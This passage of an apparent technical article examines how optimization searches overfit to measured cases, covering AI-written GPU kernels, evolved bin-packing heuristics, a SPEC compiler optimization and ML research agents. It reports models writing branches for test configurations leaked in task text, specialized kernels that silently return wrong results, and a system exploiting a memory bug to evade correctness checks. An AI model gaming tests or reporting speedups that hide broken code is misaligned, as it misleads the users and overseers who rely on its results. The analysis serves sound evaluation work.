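The other wrong answer came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution. Opus compiled a separate version of the sampler for each measured configuration (8, 16 and 32 dimensions) so that the compiler could fully unroll the loops. In one round this raised the speed at 8 dimensions from 121 to 970 billion operations per second. But the kernel uses the 32-dimension version for every size other than 8 and 16. Given 24 dimensions, it processes 32 entries when the data has only 24, and the spread of its samples is wrong by about ten standard errors. Gallego points out that someone who trusted the reported speedup of 10.6 would ship a broken sampler that looks correct.

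Gemini also compiled its kernel for fixed dimensions but kept a general version for other dimensions. GPT-5.5 did the same and added a version for 24 dimensions, which had not appeared in any of its measurements. Both kernels gave correct samples at 24 dimensions and were more than 17 times as fast as the seed. Compiling for fixed dimensions produced the speedup without causing the error, which came only from how Opus handled the other dimensions.

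### Branches for a test that the task text disclosed

The descriptions of three of the cryptography tasks mistakenly mentioned the held-out configuration. For the Keccak hash function, the description gave the exact parameters of the held-out variant, and Gemini wrote a fast path that tests for those values. For Kyber, an encryption scheme, the description listed two possible moduli, 3,329 and 8,380,417. Only the first appeared in the measured configurations, but GPT-5.5 wrote a specialized routine for each. Four winning kernels contained branches of this kind, and all four passed the held-out test.

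Gallego counts them among the 37 transfers, although they show only that the models could write code for a case they had read about. Without them, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) transferred.

To check that the disclosure caused the branches, Gallego ran the three tasks again with all three models, once with the original text and once with the held-out details removed. With the original text, four of the nine winners had a branch for the held-out configuration. Without the details, those four branches disappeared, but GPT-5.5 wrote a new one for 32-byte hashes in a signature scheme, a width it could have taken from a public standard. GPT-5.5 also tuned the paths for the other widths, and its kernel was 20.8 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration.

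The effect on speed is much less certain. Seven of nine winners passed the held-out test with the original text, and eight of nine passed without the details. The held-out speedup of GPT-5.5's Kyber kernel fell from 2.31 to 0.68, which Gallego attributes to the missing disclosure. On the same task, the speedup of Gemini's kernel rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus's kernel went from giving a wrong answer to a speedup of 2.29. Each combination was run only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

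### Strategies fitted to the measured data

Some kernels fit the measured cases without testing for them. One cryptography task sorts points into buckets and adds up each bucket. In the measured configurations, uniformly random numbers determined each point's bucket. With 16,384 points and 65,536 buckets, there was an average of one point for every four buckets. The held-out configuration had the same number of points, but about 38% of them, or some 6,200, were in a single bucket.

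Gemini's kernel gives each bucket to one thread, which adds its points one after another. This works well when nearly all buckets have only a few points. On the uneven data, one thread has thousands of additions to do while the others wait, and the speedup dropped from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus's kernel also relies on buckets having few points. It collects the points in a list with room for 1,024 matches and switches to a slow method when the list overflows, which never happens with uniform data. On the uneven data, its speedup dropped from 8.36 to 1.18. That is just enough to count as a transfer, so the 30% statistic classifies the two kernels differently even though they share a flaw.

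In another case, the slowdown was already present in the measurements. Opus's winning kernel for the magnetism task ran at 0.96 times the seed's speed on two of the three measured grids. The score, a geometric mean, still rose by a factor of 1.13, so the kernel must have been about 1.57 times as fast as the seed on the smallest grid (1.57 × 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 1.13³). The loop therefore kept a kernel that helps only on small grids. On the held-out grid, which is larger than two of the measured ones, it ran at 0.94 times the seed's speed.

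Two speedups failed to transfer because memory speed limited the kernels, not because of overfitting. Opus sped up the wave simulation on a small grid by improving its arithmetic. On the held-out grid, the seed and the new kernel both ran at 97% of the speed that the memory allows, so there was almost nothing left to gain. Gemini's number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that works with integers, hit the same limit at the largest size.

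### The wins that carried over

Most of the optimizations also worked on the held-out configuration, sometimes with no loss of speedup. Opus sped up an elliptic-curve calculation by a factor of 2.70, and by 2.71 on a different curve. Opus's kernel reads the prime and related constants from its input and passes them to every operation, so a new curve runs on the same code. For a plasma equation solver, the three models got speedups of 1.89, 2.89 and 1.93 on the measured grids, and 2.05, 2.91 and 1.86 on the held-out one.

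A kernel can branch on a parameter and still be specialized to the value that is measured. In one task, a hash function could process 2, 3 or 4 values at a time, but only 3 appeared in the measurements. Opus wrote a branch for each and optimized all of them, and its held-out speedup for 4 was 1.06. GPT-5.5 optimized only the branch for 3, and its kernel ran at 0.92 times the speed of the seed.

A kernel can pass the threshold and still lose much of its speedup. The speedup of Opus's kernel for the table-lookup task fell from 44.0 to 4.80, and that of its kernel for gravity between many bodies fell from 2.83 to 1.24. Both are still improvements, but smaller than a user would expect from the reported figures.

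The experiment used a single chip, Apple's M1 Pro, with one run for each pair of task and model and one held-out configuration per task. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 20% to 44% if the 53 wins are treated as independent, which is not quite accurate because several come from the same task. Classifying the causes also involved some judgment. A language model assigned the categories, and a second model that was not shown the first model's answers chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases. The second model attributed two of the small slowdowns to noise, including the one for the magnetism task.

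These limits affect the 30% more than they affect the individual cases. Anyone can read the Fourier transform's slow fallback in the code and estimate how much it slows the code. Gallego calls the work an existence study and proves bounds on how far such a loop can inflate a score.

### Starting from a working kernel or from scratch

Every model in that experiment started from a kernel that already worked on the held-out configuration. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip company AMD, also covers agents that write a kernel from scratch. It tested eight combinations of a coding agent (Cursor Agent, Claude Code or Codex) and a language model on 196 tasks. The agents could compile, test and time their code on several input shapes for each task. The researchers then ran the kernels on shapes the agents had not seen, such as odd sizes, very long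 and thin matrices, and sizes taken from real models.

The tasks are of three kinds. In 24 of them the agent improves a kernel in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. In 148 it improves a kernel in Triton. In the other 24 it receives only a PyTorch description of the operation and has to write a HIP kernel itself. Counting only tasks where the original code could handle the new shapes, these are the shares on which the agents' kernels were still correct:

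| Task | Correct on unseen shapes |
|---|---|
| Improve a HIP kernel | 93.6% to 100% |
| Improve a Triton kernel | 90.9% to 99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from scratch | 59.7% to 90.3% |

The ranges cover the eight combinations of agent and model. The first and last rows give a fair comparison of starting points because they use the same 24 operations, language and GPU. An existing kernel already has loops and bounds checks that work for many sizes, and an agent that edits it usually leaves them in place. An agent that starts from scratch has to decide how much memory to reserve and how far each loop should run, and the visible shapes are the obvious basis for both choices.

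In one such kernel, Opus 4.7 reserved space for 32 rows. The kernel was 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch on the visible shapes but stopped with an error when it received 64 rows. This is less common when the agent starts from working code, but it still happens. While improving an existing kernel for a loss function, Opus 4.6 set a limit of 32 channels. The new version achieved a 28.9x speedup but failed on an input with 37 channels.

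Specialized code can also fail without raising an error, which is harder to notice. A Triton kernel optimized by Opus 4.6 ran normally on an unseen shape but returned values that were wrong by as much as 4.70.

The lowest figure for kernels written from scratch, 59.7%, probably overstates the harm from unseen shapes. GPT-5.4 in Cursor did worst, failing on 8 to 11 of the 24 tasks, although about 7 of its kernels per run did not compile. Younesian and colleagues describe a measure that excludes cases where the original code fails, but that measure would still count kernels that never worked on any shape. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex shows the effect of unseen shapes more clearly, because its kernels were correct on every task with the visible shapes and on 90.3% with the unseen ones.

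Younesian and colleagues credit Triton's design for the good results in that language. A Triton program works on whole blocks of data and normally uses a mask to switch off elements beyond the edge of the array, so it tends to handle odd sizes by default. The agents also spent much of their effort on these tasks adjusting settings such as block size and number of warps, which rarely change the answer. But agents that improved HIP kernels did equally well without this protection, so the benchmark gives little evidence that the language matters once a working kernel exists. The agents also changed the Triton kernels less, which left fewer chances to break them. Their geometric mean speedup was between 1.01 and 1.31 in Triton, compared with 1.33 to 3.31 for existing HIP kernels.

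For Triton, the mean speedup on unseen shapes was within 10% of the original figure, and for HIP it often rose. These results are compatible with the slowdowns in the Metal experiment, because an average over many tasks and shapes can stay high while a few kernels become much slower. The held-out changes also differed. A new shape usually runs through the same code as the old one, while a new mode or number system may run through code that the search never timed. In the Metal experiment, 51 of the 53 winners (96%) gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, about the same share as for agents that improved existing HIP and Triton kernels.

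### One fixed shape per task

AgentKernelArena's agents could see several shapes, but many studies of AI-written kernels have used *KernelBench*, a benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab that fixes the shapes for each task. It consists of 250 PyTorch programs, from single operations to whole neural networks, that a language model has to replace with faster code. The test runs each kernel on five random inputs with the same predefined shapes and compares its output with PyTorch's. The example in the announcement adds two arrays of 128 numbers.

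The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab specialized its kernels deliberately. It explains that specialized kernels can be much faster than general ones. It aimed to "cheaply and quickly generate specialized kernels", so a kernel that works on only one shape is a success for that purpose.

The design also rewards a model for hard-coding the number 128 and leaving out checks and loops for other sizes, since these can only slow the kernel down and the score has no penalty for omitting them. PyTorch, which provides the baseline, has to work for any shape, so part of a reported speedup may come from giving up that generality. The score does not separate this part from gains due to a better algorithm. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can write a fast kernel for a known shape, but weak evidence that the kernel could replace PyTorch's in a program where shapes vary.

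Adding shapes helps only if they vary in the parameter that the code could specialize on. The Metal tasks had three measured configurations each, but for sumcheck these differed only in size. Since d was 2 in all three, a branch for d = 2 was as safe there as a hard-coded 128 is in KernelBench.

### Specialized code and faulty tests

A specialized kernel does the required work for the measured case, but other kernels score well because of a fault in the test program and may do no useful work at all. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that some of the results were false. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

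If a test program computes the correct answer with PyTorch and then releases the memory that holds it, a kernel that next requests memory for its output may receive the same block, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that writes nothing would then pass the test and run extremely fast.

KernelBench's error tolerance can also let incorrect kernels pass. The test accepts an absolute error of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes if every correct output of the task lies within 0.01 of zero. The ReLU kernel that Zhang and colleagues found, which returns its input unchanged, similarly passed only because the test data had no negative numbers.

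Later in 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana published robust-kbench in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. According to Younesian and colleagues, it responds to cheating on correctness in earlier CUDA benchmarks by using filters to make the tests more robust and language models to check the kernels.

Memory exploits and specialization need different fixes. Clearing the memory before each run makes a kernel that exploits leftover memory fail, even on the measured shape. Opus's sumcheck kernel would pass that test and any other check at d = 2, because its speedup there is real. Only measuring it at another value of d reveals the performance loss. Testing more shapes, however, may not catch a memory exploit, since the trick can work for any shape.

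### Kernels that fit no particular case

AI-written kernels can also be slow on some sizes or GPUs because the model never adapted them to any particular size or GPU. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), Redko, Ivanova and colleagues asked two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, to write CUDA kernels for three operations at ten sizes each. The prompt gave the exact size, and in half of the tests it also told the model to optimize for it. The researchers then recorded settings such as tile size, block size and loop unrolling in the resulting kernels.

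The models chose similar values at every size, and the extra instruction made no measurable difference. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. The share of correct kernels was also about the same at every size. But the best settings depended on size, and the models' usual choices made kernels take up to 1.76 times as long as necessary.

The models wrote these kernels in one attempt, without any timings, so the kernels cannot have overfitted to a measured case. Redko and colleagues suggest that the models default to values that were common in their training data.

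The pattern remained in a second experiment, which gave models feedback. Agents had up to five rounds to speed up programs in the internal language of TVM, a compiler for machine learning. On KernelBench's original sizes, they did about as well as MetaSchedule, TVM's own autotuner. On much smaller sizes, such as a matrix multiplication with 128 rows instead of 2,048, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases. The agents were optimizing for those smaller sizes, so fitting the code too closely to its target would not explain the weaker results. Both experiments used open-weight models, and neither shows how the strongest current models would do.

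A kernel's speedup on one GPU also may not carry over to another. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of generating Triton kernels with language models on 176 tasks, and timed the correct kernels on six NVIDIA GPUs. For each kernel, they divided the highest speedup over PyTorch on any of the GPUs by the lowest. The median ratio was 2.15, and the largest was 21.4. Of the correct kernels, 18% were slower than PyTorch on the A100 and 76% were slower on the L20.

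The last two figures probably do not show that the models overfitted to the A100, because the kernels were not selected for speed on one GPU. None of the five methods was designed to take information about the hardware, and according to Wang and colleagues, the feedback in such systems consists of compiler errors and wrong answers. This feedback mainly helped to repair kernels. In a system called GEAK, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7% over successive rounds, while their average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44 because the newly repaired kernels were slower than the rest. Part of the variation may come from the baseline, since Wang and colleagues timed PyTorch again on each GPU, and its own kernels may suit some GPUs better than others.

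One can tell whether a kernel is overspecialized to the measured cases or poorly tuned in general by comparing its speed with that of the code it replaced, both on those cases and on others. Compared with the seed, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform was nearly three times as fast on the measured sizes and four times slower beyond them, so measuring a larger size would have exposed the slow fallback. A kernel that uses the same tile size for every matrix may never have been close to optimal on any of them. More test cases would only confirm that it is slow, and its settings need to be tuned for the sizes and GPUs on which it will run.

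## The same failure in heuristics, compilers and machine-learning research

The search for a fast kernel follows a general procedure of producing candidates, scoring them on a few examples and keeping the best. Researchers use the same procedure to find rules for packing and scheduling, and AI agents use it to improve the training of other models. The score in these fields often measures something other than speed, such as the number of bins a packing needs or the accuracy of a trained model. It can still be a poor predictor of performance on cases that weren't used in the search.

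### Evolving a rule for packing bins

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. Assigning jobs to machines in a cluster is an example. Two simple rules are standard. First Fit puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and Best Fit puts it in the fullest bin that can still hold it.

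Both rules amount to scoring each bin and choosing the one with the highest score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites the scoring function. The search starts from Best Fit. In each step, the model receives two of the better functions found so far and writes a new one, which the system uses to pack a fixed set of test problems. A search takes about a million steps. The program around the scoring function stays the same and offers it only bins with enough room, so a bad function can waste bins but cannot overfill one.

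FunSearch produced one rule for bins of capacity 150 with item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, and another for bins of capacity 100 with sizes from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reports that the first search used 20 test problems of 120 items each and the second used five problems of 5,000 items each. Those five problems contain 25,000 items in total, but all the items follow the same distribution.

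*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five Weibull problems for a system called EoH. EoH's model writes a plain-language description of each rule as well as the code, and the search needed only about 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5.

FunSearch's rules beat Best Fit in the first tests. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound that no packing can beat. On uniform problems of the size used in the search, FunSearch's rule had an excess of 5.30%, against 5.81% for Best Fit. On the largest uniform problems, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. The Weibull rule had an excess of 0.68% at 5,000 items and 0.03% at 100,000, where Best Fit had 3.79%. These results support their conclusion that the rule generalizes across problem sizes, but the tests changed only the number of items and kept the same capacity and distribution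 of item sizes as the search.

### Results on other item sizes

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) changed the distribution and the capacity too. It tested five AI-written rules and five hand-written ones on 6,064 problems from 12 data sets, with capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. The AI-written rules were FunSearch's Weibull rule, two FunSearch rules for uniform sizes, the EoH rule, and EoC, which came from a version of EoH that works with code alone.

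Best Fit ranked first overall and was beaten on only two of the 12 data sets. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on all 12, including one with Weibull sizes but different parameters from those in the search. Its average excess was 113.21%, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit, so on average it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. Sim and colleagues also found that the original measurements were sound. On the distribution used in the search, the rule's excess at 5,000 items was 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for Best Fit.

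The other AI-written rules had mixed results. EoC ranked first on the Weibull data set and fourth overall. One of the uniform rules ranked first on a data set with capacities of 100 to 150, close to the capacity of 150 used in its search, but did poorly in general. The other uniform rule ranked second overall, and its results were close to Best Fit's on most data sets.

Sim and colleagues also tried to repair the rules by retuning the rules' constants on five new problems from each rule's original distribution. This changed the average excess over all data sets by no more than 2.5% in either direction. The uniform rule that had ranked second got worse even on problems from its original distribution. Its excess on the largest uniform problems rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than Best Fit, so five problems were evidently a poor basis for choosing its constants.

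Liu and colleagues had already published signs of trouble in 2024. They tested several rules on other problem sizes and capacities, including rules from reduced versions of their own system. All the item sizes were still Weibull. These are some of the average excesses:

| Rule | 5,000 items, capacity 100 (as in the search) | 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 1,000 items, capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
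| Best Fit | 4.08% | 4.87% | 4.50% |
| FunSearch | 0.80% | 3.78% | 6.75% |
| EoH | 0.80% | 2.24% | 2.13% |
| EoH with one type of prompt | 0.99% | 4.13% | 58.17% |
| EoC | 3.23% | 148.63% | 150.89% |

All four evolved rules beat Best Fit in the first column, and three of them are within 0.2 points of each other. One of those three needs over 50% more bins than the lower bound when the capacity changes, which can't be predicted from the first column. Liu and colleagues emphasized that their full system's rule still performed well, which is true of these tests. On the wider benchmark, though, that rule was not the best on any data set and did worse than EoC, so even the ranking of the two rules depends on the problems chosen.

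### Why the packing rules work

The uniform rule that ranked second lists 11 cases, each with its own score, but Herrmann and Pallez found that it behaves much more simply. If the item would leave 7 units or less free in some bin, the rule chooses the tightest fit. Otherwise it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. An empty bin always qualifies, so the rule never leaves a bin with more than 7 but at most 21 units free.

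Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 70 units free and another has 90. Best Fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which nothing can fill because no item is smaller than 20. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second bin and leaves a gap of 30. The first bin stays available for an item of size 63 to 70, which would fill it almost completely.

This strategy depends on small items being rare, since otherwise they could fill the gap of 10. It also needs many items still to come, or the well-fitting one may never arrive. With fewer than 90 items, Best Fit did better on average even on the uniform distribution for which FunSearch had evolved the rule.

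The original transfer tests extrapolated from 5,000 items to 100,000, but given the second condition, that direction favors the rule. A test with fewer items or smaller ones would have been more informative.

The mechanism may also explain why this uniform rule did well on unfamiliar data. Nine of the 12 data sets have capacities of 1,000 or more, where an item rarely leaves a gap as small as 21, so the rule almost always takes the first bin with enough room, as First Fit does. If so, its second place is weak evidence for the strategy the search discovered, because the rule seldom applied it.

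FunSearch's Weibull rule follows a similar strategy, but this is hard to see in its code, where one line subtracts the neighboring bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez found that the rule avoids gaps of less than about 20 only after comparing thousands of its decisions with those of a simpler rule. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code, and a reviewer could not have spotted the dependence on item size by reading it.

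They then wrote their own rule with two adjustable thresholds: a, which defines a tight fit, and b, the smallest gap allowed otherwise. With the best thresholds for each distribution, it used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the uniform problems and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull ones. Finding the thresholds takes minutes on a laptop, so a user with different items can retune the rule. With fixed thresholds, though, it is as specialized as the others. If every item is smaller than b, the rule stops filling bins of capacity c at about c − b and may use up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, which is 1.27 times for c = 100 and b = 21.

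### A compiler optimization for one benchmark

Human engineers face the same incentive when a benchmark helps sell their product. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) maintains CPU 2017, a collection of real programs that computer makers compile and time to show how fast their machines are. One of its overall scores is the geometric mean of the results from ten programs, including 523.xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats.

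According to Tom's Hardware, SPEC added a notice in early 2024 to more than 2,600 results, most of them for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. One is SPEC's (2023) result for an xFusion server. SPEC wrote in the notice that Intel's compiler sped up the xalancbmk benchmark "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" and that the optimization has "narrow applicability". SPEC kept the old results as a historical record but stopped publishing new ones that use the optimization.

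ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an affected server with a newer one that has faster processors and a later compiler without the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome estimates that the optimization raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. This is plausible because making one of ten programs 50% faster raises their geometric mean by only 4%. The comparison is rough because the servers differ in other ways, and a proper test would run one machine with and without the optimization.

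This case is milder than the worst GPU kernels. A customer who runs other software gets less speed than the score suggests, but SPEC did not report wrong answers or a slowdown in other programs. The notice does not address whether Intel's engineers meant to target the benchmark.

The notice refers to SPEC's (2020) rule that optimizations must improve performance for a wider class of programs than the benchmark itself. For the next version, CPU 2026, SPEC replaced this general rule with specific tests for a "benchmark special". An optimization is suspect if it recognizes a benchmark by name or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. It counts in an optimization's favor if it speeds up independently written, real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimization on to the median of ten with it off. It also helps if any "magic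 number" in the optimization is close to the best value for at least one real program. SPEC still allows searching for the best compiler flags.

These tests identify optimizations that help only the benchmark. They may miss an optimization that slows other programs down, because a gain on a single outside program counts in its favor even if the rest get slower. The sumcheck branch that Opus wrote for d = 2 could pass despite the slowdown at d = 3, because real programs also use d = 2.

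### Choosing a trained model by its validation score

AI agents that build machine-learning models also keep the candidate with the best score. MLE-bench tests these agents on competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its result compares well enough with those of the human entrants. The agent trains many models, scores them on validation data held back from training, and submits one, which is then scored on a hidden test set to determine the result.

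*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of running this search, including greedy search, evolutionary search and Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising and little-explored candidates. On a smaller version of the benchmark, the best combination raised the share of attempts that earned a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

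They also calculated that the medal rate would be 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method, if the agent could choose its final submission by test score. So the agents often produced a medal-winning model but submitted another that looked better on the validation data. Better selection could add more than the 8.1 points gained by improving the search.

The potential gain is probably smaller in practice, because no real agent can see the test scores and because choosing by them favors models that scored well on the test data by chance. Toledo and colleagues therefore measured an upper limit on what better selection from the same candidates could achieve.

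The validation and test data for these models come from the same competition, whereas the packing rules were applied to a new kind of problem after the search. Even so, chance differences between the two datasets are enough to make the wrong model look best. AutoResearchExam, a benchmark from the company Bespoke Labs, accounts for this by measuring agents' actual progress on a hidden test set, while the agents optimize validation scores on 29 research tasks for 24 hours each.

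### From small models to larger ones

Training a large model is expensive, so researchers often try ideas on a small one first. This is useful only if the ideas still help at the larger size. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first improved an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images. The agent then moved to a model with 22 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

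Several of the agent's earlier choices turned out to be wrong in the second phase. Switching off mixup, a technique that trains the model on blends of two images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct answer, lowered accuracy by 0.13 points in the first phase and raised it by 0.30 in the second. The agent carried over its old settings without comment and rechecked them only after a person prompted it to. The study recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and repeating the most important tests when those conditions change.

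This is weak evidence about model size, because the data set changed at the same time. The study attributes the reversals to the larger number of classes. Some differences are also tiny. On CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000 images, 0.13 points is 13 images, which could easily be chance. The mixup result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a choice can change from harmful to helpful when an agent moves to a new problem.

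Improvements to the agents themselves seem to carry over better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own harness, the program that prompts a language model, runs the code the model writes and decides what to try next. The search used only Gemini 3 Flash to choose between versions. The researchers then tested the first and last versions with that model and two stronger ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

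The final harness improved the results of all three models on ALE-Bench, a benchmark of optimization problems from programming contests. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final harness, while Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one on the same budget of $20 per run. The gains on MLE-bench were smaller. For Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error, so the new harness had no clear benefit there, but there is no sign that it did harm.

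### How the losses compare

| What the search produced | What it measured | What changed outside the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's Weibull rule | Bins used for one distribution of sizes | Item sizes and capacity | Quality: more than twice the minimum number of bins |
| Intel's compiler optimization | Speed of a benchmark program | The program | Speed: little or no gain expected |
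| Models for MLE-bench | Validation score | Only the sample of data | Quality: up to 9 to 13 points fewer medals |
| Training choices for an image model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Data set and model size | Quality: less than 1 point of accuracy per choice |
| Agent harness | Results with one language model | Language model and budget | Gains on ALE-Bench, smaller ones on MLE-bench |

None of these cases is known to have produced incorrect code, unlike the Metal experiment, with its broken sampler and wrong Barrett constant. In bin packing, this is because the fixed program around the scoring function guarantees a valid packing whatever the search produces. Restricting a search in this way keeps the results valid but does not limit how wasteful they are, as the 113% excess shows.

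The size of the loss also had little to do with how different the new cases looked. FunSearch's Weibull rule kept working when the number of items grew twentyfold, because more items only improved its results. It failed on another Weibull data set with the same capacity but item sizes drawn using different parameters. Knowing why a candidate wins is therefore a better guide to where it will fail than knowing how much the new cases differ from the measured ones.

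## Choosing the cases to optimize against

A search can respond only to differences that show up in its measurements, so the evaluation configurations largely determine what kind of code it produces. Hochgraf and Pai extend autotuning from a single input and device to sets of them. Choosing these sets takes four steps: listing everything that varies in use, finding where performance changes qualitatively, picking cases from each of the resulting ranges, and deciding how much weight to give each case.

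### Listing what varies

Shape is usually the first item on the list of properties that define a case. For a matrix multiplication, the shape is M, N and K, but the storage order of the matrices also matters. *Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection* treats the four combinations of row-by-row and column-by-column storage for A and B as separate problems. Nava Garcia and Reguly found large differences between grids with the same number of cells, so for a grid simulation the list needs to include the length of every side.

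The values in the data matter when the amount of work depends on them, as it did in the bucket-sum task. Modes and parameters, such as d in the sumcheck task, also belong on the list. So does the data type, because a tile of 32-bit numbers takes twice as much fast memory as the same tile of 16-bit numbers.

The hardware part of a test case includes the software between the program and the chip. In *GPU Goldmines*, Sharma, Levine and colleagues (2026) tuned kernels for WebGPU, an interface that lets web pages use a GPU. The browser passes each kernel to DirectX, Vulkan or Metal, depending on the operating system, so the browser and operating system are part of the case. For one matrix multiplication kernel, a setting tuned on one of four GPUs averaged 77% of the best speed on another.

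A parameter that never changes in use needs only one value in the test cases. Sharma and colleagues recommend optimizing a general library against representative sizes, and code for a particular model against the exact sizes of its weight matrices.

A small pilot test can show whether the input data matters at all. Lesoil, Acher and colleagues (2021), in *Input Sensitivity on the Performance of Configurable Systems*, ran eight programs, including a video encoder and a PDF library, with many settings on many inputs, for almost two million measurements. For each pair of inputs they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both inputs put the settings in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Their sensitivity score, with the tolerance they chose, is

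(C_max − C_min)/4 + 2 × min(Q − 1, 0.25).

C_max and C_min are the highest and lowest correlations between any two inputs. Q is the median factor by which performance worsens when a setting chosen for one input is used on another. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and Lesoil and colleagues call a program input-sensitive if its score is above 0.5. For the size of files compressed with xz, the correlations range from 0.14 to 1 and the median loss from reusing a setting is zero, so the score is 0.22. For the bitrate of videos encoded with x264, the correlations range from −0.69 to 1 and the median loss is 21%, so the score is 0.84.

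About 15 inputs are enough for a trustworthy score, but the score has to be for the quantity the user cares about. For x264's encoding time the score is only 0.39, so someone who tested only speed might wrongly conclude that one video is enough for tuning file size.

### Finding where performance changes

A *regime* is a range of cases in which the same thing limits speed, so that the same kind of candidate tends to win. Some of the boundaries follow from simple arithmetic. Take a layer of a language model with 4096×4096 weights in 16-bit numbers on an H100. N and K stay the same, and only the number of rows, M, varies. The layer's arithmetic intensity is

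4096M / (2M + 4096),

which reaches the H100's threshold of about 214 at 239 rows. Below that the layer is memory-bound, and above it compute-bound.

Another boundary comes from the rounds in which the processors work. With 128×128 tiles, each block of 128 rows adds 32 tiles. A layer with 512 rows has 128 tiles, which fit into one round on 132 processors, but a 513th row raises the number to 160 and starts a second round. Eight values of M cover these regimes:

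- 1, 8 and 100, where the kernel waits for data
- 384 and 512, where arithmetic dominates and one round is enough
- 513, just past the jump to two rounds
- 1,000, which leaves a partly filled tile at the edge
- 4,096, with eight rounds

The boundaries depend on the candidate and the hardware. With 64×64 tiles, the second round starts at 129 rows, so a search that varies the tile size should also include a 129-row case. On a V100, the threshold between waiting and calculating falls to about 149 rows.

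These estimates need to be checked, and a good way is to time several very different settings across the whole range and note where their ranking changes. If every setting slows down by the same factor at some size, that size doesn't affect the choice of setting.

Settings have to be compared at the same problem size. *Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection* reports 408 detailed profiles of kernels across 17 shapes. Across all the profiles, the share of time that the processors were active had a correlation of 0.91 with speed, but among kernels for the same shape, the average correlation was −0.001. Large problems keep a GPU busier and also run faster, so the overall correlation doesn't help in choosing a kernel.

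There are too many combinations of input shapes and settings to search them all directly. According to *WaveTune*, DeepGEMM, a matrix multiplication library, has around 10¹⁵ combinations for common input shapes. WaveTune replaces the dimensions of each input with two numbers that describe how the kernel occupies the hardware. Shapes with different dimensions but similar numbers can then share a regime, and a few of them can represent the rest.

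### Sampling strategies

Only 64 of the sizes from 1 to 4,096 are multiples of 64. A test grid with only those sizes never runs the remainder code of a 64-wide tile, which the other 4,032 sizes require. If M, N and K can each take any value in this range, all three are multiples of 64 in only one shape out of 262,144.

Powers of two have the same weakness, though less obviously. Of the 13 in the range, the seven from 64 upward divide evenly into tiles, and the six below 64 fit inside a single tile. None of them makes the kernel process a full tile and then a partial one, so a mistake in moving from one to the other would go unnoticed.

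Random sizes leave different gaps. If every size from 1 to 4,096 is equally likely, half of the draws are above 2,048 on average, and only one in 64 is 64 or less. A sample of 20 has a 73% chance of including no size that small, although these are the sizes that matter when a model generates text for a few users. It also has a 73% chance of including no multiple of 64, so the test may never run the fast path that most model dimensions use.

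Log-uniform sampling gives every doubling the same probability. The range from 1 to 4,096 contains 12 doublings, so about half of the draws are 64 or less, and about one in 12 is above 2,048. This suits quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, such as the length of a prompt. Log-uniform sampling produces multiples of 64 even less often than uniform sampling does.

A space-filling sample spreads a few cases evenly over several dimensions at once. One method, the Latin hypercube, takes ten cases, divides each dimension into ten ranges and uses every range exactly once. The strategies compare as follows:

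| Strategy | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | A wide range of sizes with few cases | Remainders, poor alignment |
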